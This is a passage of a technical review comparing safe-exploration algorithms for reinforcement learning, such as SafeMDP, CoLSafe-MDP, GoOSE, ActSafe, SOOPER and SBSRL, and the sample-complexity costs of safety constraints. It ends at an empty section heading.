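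| Agent | Share of reward |
|---|---|
| Knows safety and rewards in advance | 1.00 |
| SNO-MDP, practical early stopping | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP, guaranteed early stopping | 0.78 |
| SNO-MDP, no early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

None of the agents took an unsafe action. The agent that certified everything first earned only about half of the possible reward, but safety didn't cause all of this loss. The agent at the top of the table already knew where the rewards were, while every learner has to use samples to find them. Comparing SNO-MDP with and without guaranteed early stopping is more informative, because both agents had to learn the rewards and were equally safe. The agent without early stopping earned 0.29 less because of certification that the task didn't need.

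The loss also depends on how long the agent works after certification. If certification takes up half of a run and earns nothing, the agent loses half of the possible reward. In a run ten times as long, it would lose 5%. Wachi and Sui didn't test an agent that ignores safety, so their results show how much time a strict agent can waste, but not whether an unconstrained one would have earned more.

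### Less computing, more steps

These methods also need a lot of computation. The time a Gaussian process takes to update grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so six times as many measurements take about 216 times as long. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements taken within a distance λ of each state. Its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, keeps running totals for every state. A new measurement changes only the totals for nearby states, so each update takes the same short time however long the agent has been exploring.

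Like SNO-MDP, the algorithm certifies first and optimises reward afterwards. Its proofs require a known *L* and a known safe start, but not the additional smoothness assumption that Wachi and Sui make. In return, it has to allow for the fact that measurements taken at a distance may differ from the true value. With *n* measurements nearby, all weighted equally, the estimate's margin of error is

$$L\lambda + \frac{\sigma \sqrt{1+n}}{n} \sqrt{2 \ln\left(\frac{2|S|}{\delta}\sqrt{1+n}\right)}$$

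where σ describes the noise in each measurement, |*S*| is the number of states and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Murali and colleagues used *L* = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05 on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. With these settings, the margin of error is 0.33 after one measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. The first term stays at 0.08 no matter how many measurements the agent takes.

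Murali and colleagues prove that the first phase takes at most *D* · |*S*| · *N* steps, where *D* is the longest distance between any two certified states, |*S*| is the number of states, and *N* is the number of measurements needed to bring a state's margin of error down to a chosen target. The agent travels to each state for a measurement at most *N* times, so it makes at most |*S*| · *N* trips of at most *D* steps each.

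On a 20 by 20 grid where every cell is safe, the longest trip is between opposite corners, so *D* is 38. If *N* is 10, the bound is 38 × 400 × 10 = 152,000 steps. An agent that swept the grid row by row without checking anything would visit every cell in 399 steps. The bound is only an upper limit, though, and Murali and colleagues expect the agent to finish sooner because each measurement also reduces the uncertainty of nearby states. Showing that even a better algorithm would need that many steps would require proving a lower bound.

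Even 152,000 steps would give only a weak guarantee about reward. With the settings above, ten measurements per state and a discount factor of 0.99, the final policy's total discounted reward could fall about 28 short of the best safe policy's. If no step earns more than 1, the best possible total is 100. More measurements would lower the limit on the shortfall, but not below 16 unless λ changes, because the margin of error includes a fixed term.

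In a simulated test on a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain, CoLSafe-MDP needed 0.79 seconds of computing for its exploration phase, compared with 10.73 seconds for SNO-MDP with early stopping. It had no safety violations, while SNO-MDP had one. But Murali and colleagues concede that their algorithm trades sample efficiency for faster computing, since it expands its safe set more cautiously and needs more iterations. They don't say how many more, and readers can't work it out from their reward chart because it uses a normalised count of steps.

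The final policy also earned more on the Martian terrain, with a mean reward of 0.981 compared with 0.567. Murali and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm certifying nearly three times as many safe states, which gave it more terrain to choose from. If so, slower certification might eventually lead to a better policy. But they report 1,979 certified states on a grid of only 1,600 cells without explaining the count, so their explanation needs checking. On the synthetic grid, the two methods' best rewards were similar.

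Whether it is worth using more samples to save computing time depends on how long each step takes. CoLSafe-MDP saved about ten seconds of computing during exploration. On a robot that takes one second per step, ten extra steps would use up that saving. In a simulator that runs a million steps per second, it would take ten million. Accidents in a simulator are harmless, so strict safety is most useful on physical machines, where extra steps take the most time. On those machines, the case for CoLSafe-MDP depends more on whether the machine can run the slower method at all. Murali and colleagues have in mind a rover with little computing power on board, and a Gaussian process needs more and more computation as the run gets longer.

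### Whether the agent survives its mistakes

The argument that staying safe requires more samples assumes that an agent with fewer safety restrictions can keep exploring after an error. A rover that tips over on Mars, for example, can't collect any more training data.

Turchetta and colleagues stopped each run at the first unsafe action. A rover that moved at random explored for a while before it attempted one. A second always headed for the most uncertain place on the map, and its route took it over the edge of the crater. A third avoided steep slopes but didn't check that it could get back, and it soon had no safe route to its next target. SafeMDP explored far more of the map than any of them. Because an unsafe action ended the run, caution gave the agent more samples to learn from, just as a mask lengthens episodes.

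Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that classical exploration algorithms have guarantees only if the agent can get from any state to any other, which isn't true of a machine that can break. They note that unsafe algorithms aren't guaranteed to finish exploring such environments either. The guarantees for unguided exploration therefore don't show that it would beat a cautious agent there.

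A rough calculation shows how much depends on what happens after an error. Suppose one-sixth of the cells in a 20 by 20 grid are unsafe, the same share as in Murali and colleagues' Martian test, and an agent enters new cells without regard for safety.

- If the first error is final and the unsafe cells are scattered at random, the agent visits an average of five new safe cells before its run ends. Real hazards tend to cluster, so it might get further, but it is unlikely to see much of the grid.
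- If an error sends the agent back to the start, it can still explore the whole grid. It needs about 400 steps to visit every cell, plus up to 38 steps to get back after each of 67 errors. Ignoring detours, that is about 3,000 steps.
- If an error only adds to the cost, the agent needs just the 399 steps of the sweep, with 67 violations.

A cautious agent easily explores more than the first agent. It would probably need more steps than the other two if it had to certify cells one at a time from noisy measurements. But the figure of 3,000 is for an agent that remembers every error and plans its route. An agent that acts at random could need far more, as one did on the walkway.

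Episodes in the Safety Gym tasks continue after an unsafe interaction, so an agent that had to certify every state as safe would use extra samples on the proofs without getting longer episodes.

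## Whether the extra samples are unavoidable

Murali and colleagues' bound for CoLSafe-MDP leaves open whether a better algorithm could stay safe with far fewer steps. For some safety requirements, researchers have proved that every algorithm needs the extra samples. Whether the extra samples are avoidable depends mainly on whether the agent may slightly exceed its budget.

### Upper and lower bounds

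An upper bound guarantees that *N* samples are enough for a particular algorithm. A lower bound shows that, for any algorithm, there is at least one environment where it needs at least *N* samples. If the two bounds have the same formula, no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. If researchers have only an upper bound, and it rises when they add a safety requirement, the increase may be due to an inefficient algorithm or a loose proof.

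Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, cite a lower bound for unconstrained learners. With *S* states, *A* actions and *H* steps per episode, such a learner needs on the order of *SAH*³/ε² episodes to get within ε of the best return. For a walkway with ten cells, four actions, 20-step episodes and an ε of 0.1, the formula gives 32 million episodes. Yet an agent that never repeated a fatal action in the same cell reached the goal after an average of 184 steps.

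These figures don't conflict, because the lower bound applies to the hardest environment of that size, which might have random transitions and a reward at every step. The walkway is much easier. Such formulas also leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the number of samples grows as a requirement gets stricter but are little help in predicting how long a particular run will take.

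### When only the final policy has to be safe

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, compared two versions of the problem. In both, the learner must return a policy whose reward is within ε of the best that the budget permits. The relaxed version lets this policy exceed the budget by up to ε, and the strict version doesn't let it exceed the budget at all. With a discount factor γ, the numbers of samples are on the order of

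$$\text{relaxed: } \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\, \epsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{strict: } \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\, \epsilon^2\, \zeta^2}$$

Here ζ = *d* − min *J_c*(π) is the safety margin, the amount by which the safest possible policy stays under the budget. The relaxed formula is the same as for a learner without a constraint. The strict one is larger, and Vaswani and colleagues proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the increase in the worst case.

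A one-step task shows where ζ comes from. Suppose a profitable action has a reward of 1 and a cost exactly equal to the budget, while a careful action has no reward and a cost of ζ below the budget. The best policy always takes the profitable action, but the learner's estimate of that action's cost could be wrong by 0.05. In the relaxed version with an ε of 0.05, the learner can still take the profitable action every time. In the strict version, it must allow for the action being 0.05 over the budget and take the careful action often enough to compensate. That is 9% of the time with a ζ of 0.5, and 50% of the time with a ζ of 0.05. To get back to 9% with the smaller ζ, the learner must know the cost to within 0.005. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so making ζ ten times smaller requires 100 times as many samples, which is why the formula contains 1/ζ².

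In longer tasks, the strict bound is larger than the relaxed one by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)ζ)². If γ is 0.99 and the cost per step is at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100. The strict bound is then 4 times the unconstrained one if the margin ζ is 50, and 400 times if it is 5. A strict requirement therefore adds far fewer samples when some policy is much safer than required.

The learner in these theorems, however, can query any state, so it doesn't explore. It has a generative model, which *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) defines as an oracle that takes any state and action and returns a random next state. On the walkway, the learner could sample the result of a sideways step from the tenth cell without walking there or falling. It queries every action in every state equally often, builds its own model from the results and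 plans within it. The theorems show how much information the learner needs, but not whether an agent could gather it safely.

Liu, Li and Yang removed the generative model, so their agent learns from live episodes and has to reach a state to learn about it. They still obtained a relaxed bound of *SAH*³/ε² episodes, the same as without a constraint, and a strict bound of *SAH*⁵/(ε²ζ²). The 1/ζ² is unavoidable here too, because a generative model can be used to simulate live episodes. An algorithm that beat the lower bound in live episodes would therefore also beat it with a generative model, which Vaswani and colleagues proved impossible.

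The agent may still have accidents while it learns. Liu, Li and Yang use the weaker measure of total violations, in which episodes under the budget offset episodes over it. Even their strictly safe final policy is safe only on average. In each episode it follows a policy chosen at random from those used in training, and some of these may exceed the budget as long as the average stays within it.

The same factor appears in other versions of the problem. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a strict bound that grows with 1/ζ² for agents that maximise their average reward over an endless run. In *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025), ζ is the largest margin by which a single policy can meet all the constraints, so one tight constraint is enough to make ζ small.

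### What "nearly no additional" samples means

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) requires safety during exploration. Its title suggests that this takes almost no extra samples, even though it should make learning harder. Part of the explanation is that the agent explores without any reward. It receives a reward function, and perhaps a new cost and budget, only afterwards, and then has to compute a good policy from the data it already has.

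Huang and colleagues scale costs so that an episode's total is at most 1. They use "safe" to mean that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost within the budget, so an agent on the walkway could still fall occasionally.

The agent also starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is at least κ below the budget, and it knows κ. The baseline doesn't have to earn much reward. Huang and colleagues point out that many engineering systems already have a solution that people have verified as safe. Their algorithm, SWEET, works as follows when the environment has a limited number of states:

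1. The agent runs the baseline policy and estimates the environment's transition probabilities. It already knows what each action costs.
2. It calculates the baseline's cost from this model, plus an allowance for error. It keeps running the baseline until the total is at least κ/2 below the budget.
3. It then considers every policy whose estimated cost plus allowance is within the budget, and runs the one it is most uncertain about.
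4. It updates the model and repeats step 3 until even the most uncertain of these policies has a small allowance for error.

The agent can also learn about dangerous behaviour this way, because a safe policy may include a little of it. Suppose the budget is 0.1, the baseline's cost is 0.05 and an unfamiliar policy might have a cost of 1. The agent can follow the unfamiliar policy in one episode out of 19, chosen at random, and the baseline in the others. The expected cost is then within the budget even if the unfamiliar policy always fails. A rover that must never enter an unsafe state couldn't do this.

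The agent learns more slowly about behaviour that it can try only occasionally. To make up for this, it has to reduce its uncertainty about the safe policies further than it otherwise would. Without a constraint, the bound is *HS*²*A*/ε² episodes. With safe exploration, and no constraint on the final policy, it is

$$\frac{H S^2 A}{\zeta^2} \left( \frac{1}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{1}{\kappa^2} \right)$$

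The word "nearly" refers to these margins, which Huang and colleagues treat as constants. If they are fixed, both bounds grow at the same rate as ε shrinks, and the ratio of the safe bound to the other approaches 1/ζ². In the example with a budget of 0.1, κ is 0.05, and ζ is 0.1 if the safest policy has no cost. The safe bound is then 500 times the other when ε is 0.1, and 104 times when ε is 0.01. Because ζ can't be larger than the budget, a budget of 0.01 makes the safe bound at least 10,000 times the other.

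The factor is even larger if the final policy has to satisfy a new constraint. If the margin for that constraint is also 0.1 and ε is 0.1, the factor is about 10,400. For environments with very many states but a simple underlying structure, the margin of the baseline also affects the main term, and the factor in the example is at least 40,000. Huang and colleagues are referring to these factors when they state that their bounds match or beat the best earlier ones for unconstrained learners "up to some constant factors". They don't prove a lower bound, so a better algorithm might reduce some of these factors.

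The unconstrained learner used for comparison also needs many samples, because it has to prepare for any possible reward. If returns are scaled to a maximum of 1, the bound for a learner that knows its task is *SAH*/ε², which is smaller by a factor of *S*. The title therefore doesn't imply that a safe agent learns a single task about as fast as an unconstrained one.

### No violation in any episode

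When an agent has a single task, researchers usually measure its losses by regret. The regret of the best algorithms grows as √*K* over *K* episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks as 1/√*K*. An algorithm with twice the regret needs four times as many episodes to reach the same average loss.

Early algorithms of this kind let violations grow with √*K* as well. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced OptPess-LP, an algorithm that reduces them further. It starts from a safe baseline policy and, with high probability, never runs a policy whose expected cost exceeds the budget. It assumes that rarely tried actions have a high reward, which encourages the agent to explore them, and a high cost, which stops it from trying them too soon.

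A second algorithm by Liu, Zhou and colleagues needs only a cost below the budget that some policy is known to achieve, not the baseline policy itself. It keeps the total violation below a constant, however long training lasts. For the 20-step walkway and a margin of 0.05, their formula gives a constant of about 5 trillion, even before logarithmic factors. An episode on the walkway can have at most one fall, so the guarantee has no effect in any run of realistic length. The guarantee also lets episodes below the budget offset episodes above it.

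*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) reduced the regret bound for zero violation by a factor of √*S*, to the order of *H*³*S*√(*AK*)/κ. It lists *H*²*S*√(*AK*) for comparable algorithms that allow violations. The bound for zero violation is larger by a factor of *H*/κ, which is 400 for 20-step episodes and a margin κ of 0.05. If both bounds were exact, the safe agent would need 160,000 times as many episodes to reach the same average loss. But both are upper bounds, so they don't show that safety requires that many extra episodes.

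Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, have now proved upper and lower bounds that match. In their setting, the reward can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. Leaving out the dependence on *S*, *A* and *H*, the regret for zero violation is on the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{K}}{\zeta} + \frac{1}{\kappa\, \zeta}$$

The main term of this bound has ζ where earlier bounds had the baseline's margin κ. The difference matters if the baseline is barely safe but much safer policies exist. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm first looks for such a policy by mixing unfamiliar policies with the baseline, as in the example of one episode in 19, until it finds one with a margin of at least ζ/2. It then uses that policy as its new baseline. The search takes on the order of 1/(κζ) episodes, which is the second term in the bound.

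With a million episodes, a κ of 0.01 and a ζ of 0.1, the formula gives a regret of 11,000. Keeping the original baseline would give 100,000, and an unconstrained agent would have about 1,000.

The lower bound uses the same reasoning as the single-step example. Suppose a high-reward action has a cost that is either exactly on the budget or 1/√*K* above it. The agent can't reliably tell these cases apart in *K* episodes, so it has to assume the higher cost and take a lower-reward action with a probability of about 1/(ζ√*K*). Over *K* episodes, it loses about √*K*/ζ in reward. Reducing the average loss to ε takes about 1/(ε²ζ²) episodes, the same dependence on ε and ζ as in the bound by Vaswani and colleagues. The hard cases in the proof have only one step per episode and three actions, so the extra samples aren't due to a large environment.

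Zuo and Stradi cite an earlier proof that the √*K*/ζ term is unavoidable for any algorithm whose total violation grows more slowly than √*K*. An algorithm can avoid the term under a slightly looser requirement, which lets total violation grow as fast as √*K*. Over a million episodes, this allows a total violation of about 1,000, or 0.001 per episode. If each unit of cost is a collision, that means about 1,000 extra collisions.

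### How the bounds fit together

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The first three bounds are numbers of samples or episodes, and the last two are regret.

| Result | What the learner has | What must be safe | Bound | Extra factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaswani and colleagues, relaxed | Free queries about any state | Final policy, to within ε | *SA*/((1 − γ)³ε²) | None |
| Vaswani and colleagues, strict | Free queries about any state | Final policy | *SA*/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) | 1/((1 − γ)ζ)², unavoidable |
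| Huang and colleagues | Safe baseline, no reward | Expected cost in every episode | (*HS*²*A*/ζ²)(1/ε² + 1/κ²) | (1 + ε²/κ²)/ζ², no lower bound |
| Bura and colleagues | Safe baseline | Expected cost in every episode | *H*³*S*√(*AK*)/κ | *H*/κ over methods that allow violations |
| Zuo and Stradi | Safe baseline | Expected cost in every episode | √*K*/ζ + 1/(κζ) | 1/ζ plus the search, unavoidable |

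The results of Huang and colleagues and Vaswani and colleagues are compatible, because Huang and colleagues hold the margins fixed and study how the number of samples grows as ε shrinks, while Vaswani and colleagues also study what happens as the margin shrinks. Someone can expect to need a modest number of extra samples if they have a generous budget and a very safe fallback policy, but not if their safest policy barely meets the budget.

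None of the bounds in the table covers an agent that must never enter an unsafe state. That requirement sets the budget to zero, and since no policy can have a negative cost, ζ is also zero and the formulas with ζ in the denominator become infinite. This makes sense because no number of accident-free episodes can prove that the probability of an accident is exactly zero. To meet this requirement, an agent needs prior knowledge, such as SafeMDP's limit on how fast safety changes or a shield's list of possible transitions.

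### Environments where safety makes learning easier

Algorithms with similar regret bounds can perform very differently in practice. When Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP, its regret grew in proportion to the number of episodes for a very long time, although its bound grows only with √*K*. The algorithm was so pessimistic about costs that it kept choosing the baseline policy and hardly explored. Their own algorithm easily outperformed it in simulations, although the two bounds differ only by a factor of √*S*. It did better because it is also optimistic about transitions, planning with the most favourable probabilities that its data allow, while being just as cautious about costs.

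The number of extra samples also depends on the environment, and it can even be negative. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) analyses tasks in which the expected cost must stay under a limit at every step. The agent starts without a known safe policy and may violate the limit while it learns, but the total violation grows no faster than √*K*. The agent's regret has one part that depends on how random the returns of safe policies are, and another that depends on how hard it is to identify unsafe actions.

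Suppose the walkway has a side bridge whose reward is randomly either zero or large. An unconstrained learner has to cross the bridge many times to find out whether its average reward is higher than the walkway's. If the bridge is unsafe, a constrained learner only has to find that out, and can then ignore the reward. When everything that remains once unsafe options are ruled out is predictable, Zuo and colleagues' bound on regret grows only with powers of the logarithm of *K*, far more slowly than √*K*.

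The saving disappears if the bridge's cost is only slightly over the limit. An agent with noisy cost measurements needs roughly 100 times as many crossings to detect an excess of 0.05 as to detect one of 0.5. Zuo and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can avoid using samples to identify unsafe actions. Rare dangers also remove the saving, because the agent may cross the bridge many times before it finds out that the bridge occasionally leads to a place with no safe way out.

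## Whether directing exploration inside the safe region recovers the loss

A safe agent may learn slowly because staying safe takes samples, or because it explores parts of the safe region that don't matter for its task. SafeMDP, for example, expands its safe set in every direction. If poorly directed exploration causes most of the delay, an agent that chooses better among its safe options should recover most of the loss.

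The cleanest test is to keep the safety rule fixed and change only where the agent goes. Yang and colleagues came close to this. They compared two equally safe guides and found that students needed fewer samples with the guide that moved around more.

### Certifying only what the task requires

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, criticise algorithms like their own SafeMDP for learning about the safety of every state, including states the task never needs. Their alternative, GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), is an add-on for a learner that ignores safety. The learner proposes where to go, and GoOSE finds out whether the agent can safely go there:

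1. GoOSE keeps two sets of states. The pessimistic set contains the states it has certified as safe. The optimistic set contains every state that might still turn out to be safe.
2. The learner proposes a state from the optimistic set.
3. If that state is also in the pessimistic set, the agent goes there and the learner gets its observation.
4. If not, GoOSE ranks the uncertified states by how useful they are for reaching the proposed state, for instance by the length of the remaining path. It then takes a measurement inside the safe set that could help certify the most useful of them.
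5. It repeats step 4 until it has either certified the proposed state or ruled it out. If it rules the state out, the learner proposes another.

Suppose the safety value of a certified cell lies between 0.1 and 0.5, the threshold is 0, and safety can change by at most 0.2 per cell. The neighbouring cell's value could be as low as −0.1, so GoOSE can't certify it yet. But even if safety falls at the maximum rate, the value could be as high as 0.3, so the cell stays in the optimistic set and the learner may propose it. Three cells away, a fall at the maximum rate gives −0.1 even from the upper bound of 0.5, so GoOSE excludes that cell unless measurements at another cell support including it.

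Directing exploration toward the goal could greatly reduce the number of cells an agent must certify as safe. On an open grid, an agent that expands its safe set evenly certifies 220 cells around its starting point to cover everything within ten moves. If the goal is ten moves away, a direct route needs only ten of those cells.

The measured saving was smaller. Turchetta and colleagues generated 800 grid worlds with 20 to 90 cells per side and counted the safety measurements each method took before it found a safe path to a goal. GoOSE needed 2.5 times fewer than SafeMDP on average. They then ran 64 scenarios on maps of Mars measuring 1 to 1.5 km per side, and included SEO, a 2018 algorithm that seeks a good policy while exploring safely. These results are percentages of SafeMDP's figures:

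| Method | Measurements | Cost of the route travelled | Computing time per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GoOSE | 30.0% | 12.7% | 37.8% |
| SEO | 38.4% | 0.7% | 518% |

GoOSE took the fewest measurements, but SEO's route cost was about 18 times lower. If every move counts as a sample, route cost is the more relevant measure. Turchetta and colleagues expected SEO to have the lower route cost because it is designed to minimize that cost, while GoOSE is designed to take few measurements. They suggest that GoOSE could give distant states lower priority. However, SEO isn't guaranteed to find a safe path if one exists.

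The comparison with SafeMDP nearly isolates the effect of directing exploration, since GoOSE is equivalent to SafeMDP if it ranks all states equally. But GoOSE also certifies states as safe in fewer updates. When certifying each state in a chain makes it possible to certify the next, SafeMDP needs an update for every link, while GoOSE needs only one for the whole chain. Some of the saving may come from this faster certification.

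GoOSE's worst-case guarantee is no better than SafeMDP's, because a learner might query every state. Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE only with other safe methods, so their experiments show that directing exploration makes a safe agent faster, but not whether it becomes as fast as an agent that ignores safety.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about safety

GoOSE relies on a learner that can already suggest roughly where to go. When rewards are rare, an agent may do better by exploring where its model of the environment is most uncertain. The agent can combine optimism about the rewards of unfamiliar actions with pessimism about their safety costs, as OptPess-LP does.

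Suppose an agent has a cost budget of 25 per episode and has already incurred a cost of 10. It can choose among three routes. For each unit of uncertainty, it adds 5 to the route's predicted reward and 3 to its predicted cost:

| Route | Predicted reward | Predicted further cost | Uncertainty | Optimistic reward | Pessimistic total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50 | 5 | 0 | 50 | 15 |
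| Nearby | 44 | 6 | 2 | 54 | 22 |
| Distant | 48 | 6 | 4 | 68 | 28 |

The distant route has the highest optimistic reward, but its pessimistic cost is over the budget, so the agent takes the nearby route. A greedy agent with the same safety rule would take the familiar route, which has the highest predicted reward. An agent without pessimism would take the distant route, because its predicted total cost is only 16.

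If data from the nearby route reduce the uncertainty about the distant route from 4 to 2, the distant route's pessimistic cost falls to 22 and the agent is allowed to try it. If that route's true reward is 60, the directed agent learns this in two episodes, while the greedy agent never learns it because it keeps taking the familiar route.

In *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), the agent explores first and seeks reward later. It starts with at least one policy that is known to be safe. In each episode of the first phase, it considers only policies whose expected cost stays within the budget under the worst model that fits its data, and it runs the one that takes it through the situations it is most uncertain about. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward under the same kind of cost rule.

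One experiment compared this kind of exploration with and without pessimism. The agents explored a simulated pendulum or a pole on a cart for ten episodes, then used their learned models to plan how to swing it upright. ActSafe incurred no safety cost while it explored. Safety costs were incurred by a version that planned with its average model and by OPAX, an algorithm that also seeks uncertainty but ignores safety. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than either, which As and colleagues attribute to its pessimism. Directing exploration well therefore didn't recover the whole loss in this experiment.

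In another experiment, As and colleagues tested the effect of directing exploration on three Safety Gym tasks, modified so that the agent got no reward for partial progress. They compared ActSafe with a greedy version that collected data only by pursuing this rare reward. ActSafe did much better in all three tasks and exceeded the cost budget only once. The greedy version apparently kept the same cost constraint, in which case the difference comes from directing exploration. Greedy agents are most likely to get stuck when rewards are rare, so the benefit would probably be smaller if the reward guided the agent towards the goal.

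On a cart-pole task with rare rewards, another experiment compared ActSafe with an agent that explored using uniformly random actions. The random agent learned a worse policy because it gathered too little useful data, even though it wasn't restricted to safe behaviour at first.

In the Safety Gym tasks, the agents saw only camera images, and ActSafe's model was a set of neural networks. Such a model can't usefully predict danger until it has some data, so every agent first had a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which violations didn't count. According to As and colleagues, this was less than 5% of the data, but it means that "safe during learning" applies only after the warm-up.

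### Improving on a safe but mediocre policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, point out that an agent that explores first has to learn policies unrelated to its task. It also loses reward while exploring, as SNO-MDP did while it certified states. Their algorithm, SOOPER, pursues reward and information together. It starts with a prior policy that is safe but may perform poorly, which could come from an imperfect simulator or recorded data.

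1. The learner proposes an action. SOOPER adds up the cost incurred so far and a pessimistic estimate of the cost if the agent takes this action and the prior policy then finishes the episode.
2. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. If not, the prior policy takes over.
3. After the episode, SOOPER adds the data to its model, an ensemble of neural networks that all learn to predict the next state. Where their predictions disagree, the model is uncertain.
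4. The learner practises in simulated episodes generated by the model. It gets a bonus for visiting uncertain situations. A simulated episode ends whenever the prior policy would take over, and the learner then receives a low estimate of the reward that the prior would have earned from there.
5. The agent returns to the real environment with the improved policy.

For example, if a takeover ends a simulated episode that has earned 30, and the prior would earn at least 10 more, the episode's total is 40. The learner does better if it can find a route that earns 50 without triggering a takeover. In practice, takeovers became less frequent over training.

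Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's expected cost stays within the budget. They assume that the prior policy is safe under every model plausible at the start, and that the environment is regular enough for the agent to generalise from limited data. They also prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes if the environment is simple enough to learn.

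The tests of SOOPER covered five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a car that drives around obstacles, with five seeds for each. The prior policies came from simulators with slightly different physics. The three competitors, SAILR, CRPO and a primal-dual method, started from the same priors. SAILR also relies on a backup policy, while the other two are constrained learners. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on every task, and it matched or beat the final reward of every competitor that did so. But SOOPER differs from its competitors in both how it stays safe and how it explores, so these results don't isolate the effect of directing exploration.

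Changing only the size of the exploration bonus isolates the effect of directing exploration, because the takeover rule stays the same. Wendl and colleagues did this on the cart-pole task and found that an intermediate bonus gave the lowest regret. With a small bonus, the agent didn't enlarge its set of safe policies enough to find better ones. With a large bonus, it kept investigating unfamiliar situations and earned less reward as a result. The bonus size mattered less as training went on, which suggests, from this one task, that directing exploration affects the speed of learning more than what the agent can eventually learn.

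A further experiment separated two uses of the prior policy. Wendl and colleagues trained a prior to reach a goal with a radius of 0.3, then halved the radius, which made the goal harder to find. They gave each agent 200 episodes:

| How the agent stays safe | Where its own policy starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SOOPER, prior takes over | Prior policy | Learned fastest |
| SAILR, robot brakes | Prior policy | Stayed safe but learned more slowly |
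| SOOPER, prior takes over | From scratch | Didn't converge |
| Robot brakes | From scratch | Didn't converge |

The first and third agents had the same safety rule, but only the first started with a policy that could already find a larger goal. So on this task, the starting policy mattered more than a good fallback, and the exploration bonus couldn't make up for the lack of that policy within 200 episodes. As with the expert drivers described earlier, much of the benefit came from knowledge of the task.

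SOOPER also worked on a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five seeds, it ended with about twice the reward of its prior policy and stayed within its safety budget throughout. As with Padalkar's robot arm, the experiment had no unguided learner for comparison.

### Exploring only when necessary

An exploration bonus needs tuning, as SOOPER's cart-pole results show. Vignola and colleagues' algorithm, SBSRL, instead sets a minimum for how informative the policy must be. The agent pursues reward as long as its policy meets that minimum, and explores deliberately only when it doesn't.

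1. The algorithm starts with a rough model of the environment and a limit on how wrong the model can be. At least one policy must be safe under every model within this limit.
2. It draws a number of plausible models and adjusts them as data come in, so that each still fits what the agent has observed.
3. It looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that meets two conditions. The policy's cost must stay under a slightly reduced budget in every one of the plausible models, and the total uncertainty along its path must reach a threshold.
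4. The agent runs this policy for an episode, and the algorithm updates its models.
5. When no safe policy reaches the uncertainty threshold any more, the algorithm drops that condition and returns the safe policy with the highest predicted reward.

In the example with three routes, a threshold of 1 would exclude the familiar route, because the agent has nothing left to learn from it. The agent would take the nearby route first. Once the distant route was permitted, the agent would prefer it, because its predicted reward is higher (48 versus 44).

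With a threshold of zero, the agent is greedy but follows the same safety rule. Vignola and colleagues included this setting when they compared several thresholds. They found that a very high threshold worsened performance because no safe policy could reach it, so the algorithm dropped the requirement early and the agent soon behaved as it did with a threshold of zero. This implies that a moderate amount of directed exploration was better than none. But the requirement made little difference in the first episode on the pendulum task, because the agent knew so little that even the greedy policy was informative.

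Vignola and colleagues also compared SBSRL on the pendulum task with two versions of ActSafe, which explored for three and five episodes before optimizing for reward. SBSRL reached a good policy sooner than both over five seeds. To make the comparison fair, they used 30 plausible models for each method and sampled from them in the same way. However, they report that SBSRL could stay safe with a smaller safety margin than ActSafe required, so the smaller margin may partly explain the faster learning.

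Other experiments kept the exploration method and removed the pessimism, which As and colleagues had also done with ActSafe. The comparison agent had to stay within the budget only on average across the models, instead of in each one. Suppose five models predict costs of 10, 12, 15, 20 and 33 for a policy, and the budget is 25. The average is 18, so the comparison agent may run the policy. SBSRL rejects it because the fifth model's prediction exceeds the budget.

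On five simulated tasks, SBSRL performed about as well as this less cautious agent and stayed within the budget in every run. Each SBSRL agent used five neural networks as its plausible models, all trained on recorded data before live training began. In ActSafe, by contrast, pessimism reduced the final reward. The difference is likely due to the recorded data, which made SBSRL's models more certain from the start. When the models' predictions are similar, the worst prediction is close to the average, so pessimism rules out few policies.

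The policy that collected the recorded data could be unsafe, and SBSRL's results don't include its violations. Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL on the same kind of real car that Wendl and colleagues used, after first collecting 25,000 steps with a safe but mediocre policy. SBSRL improved on that policy over 75 episodes and stayed within its cost budget, while the less cautious version incurred higher costs. The test used only three seeds.

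### Whether the model saves the samples

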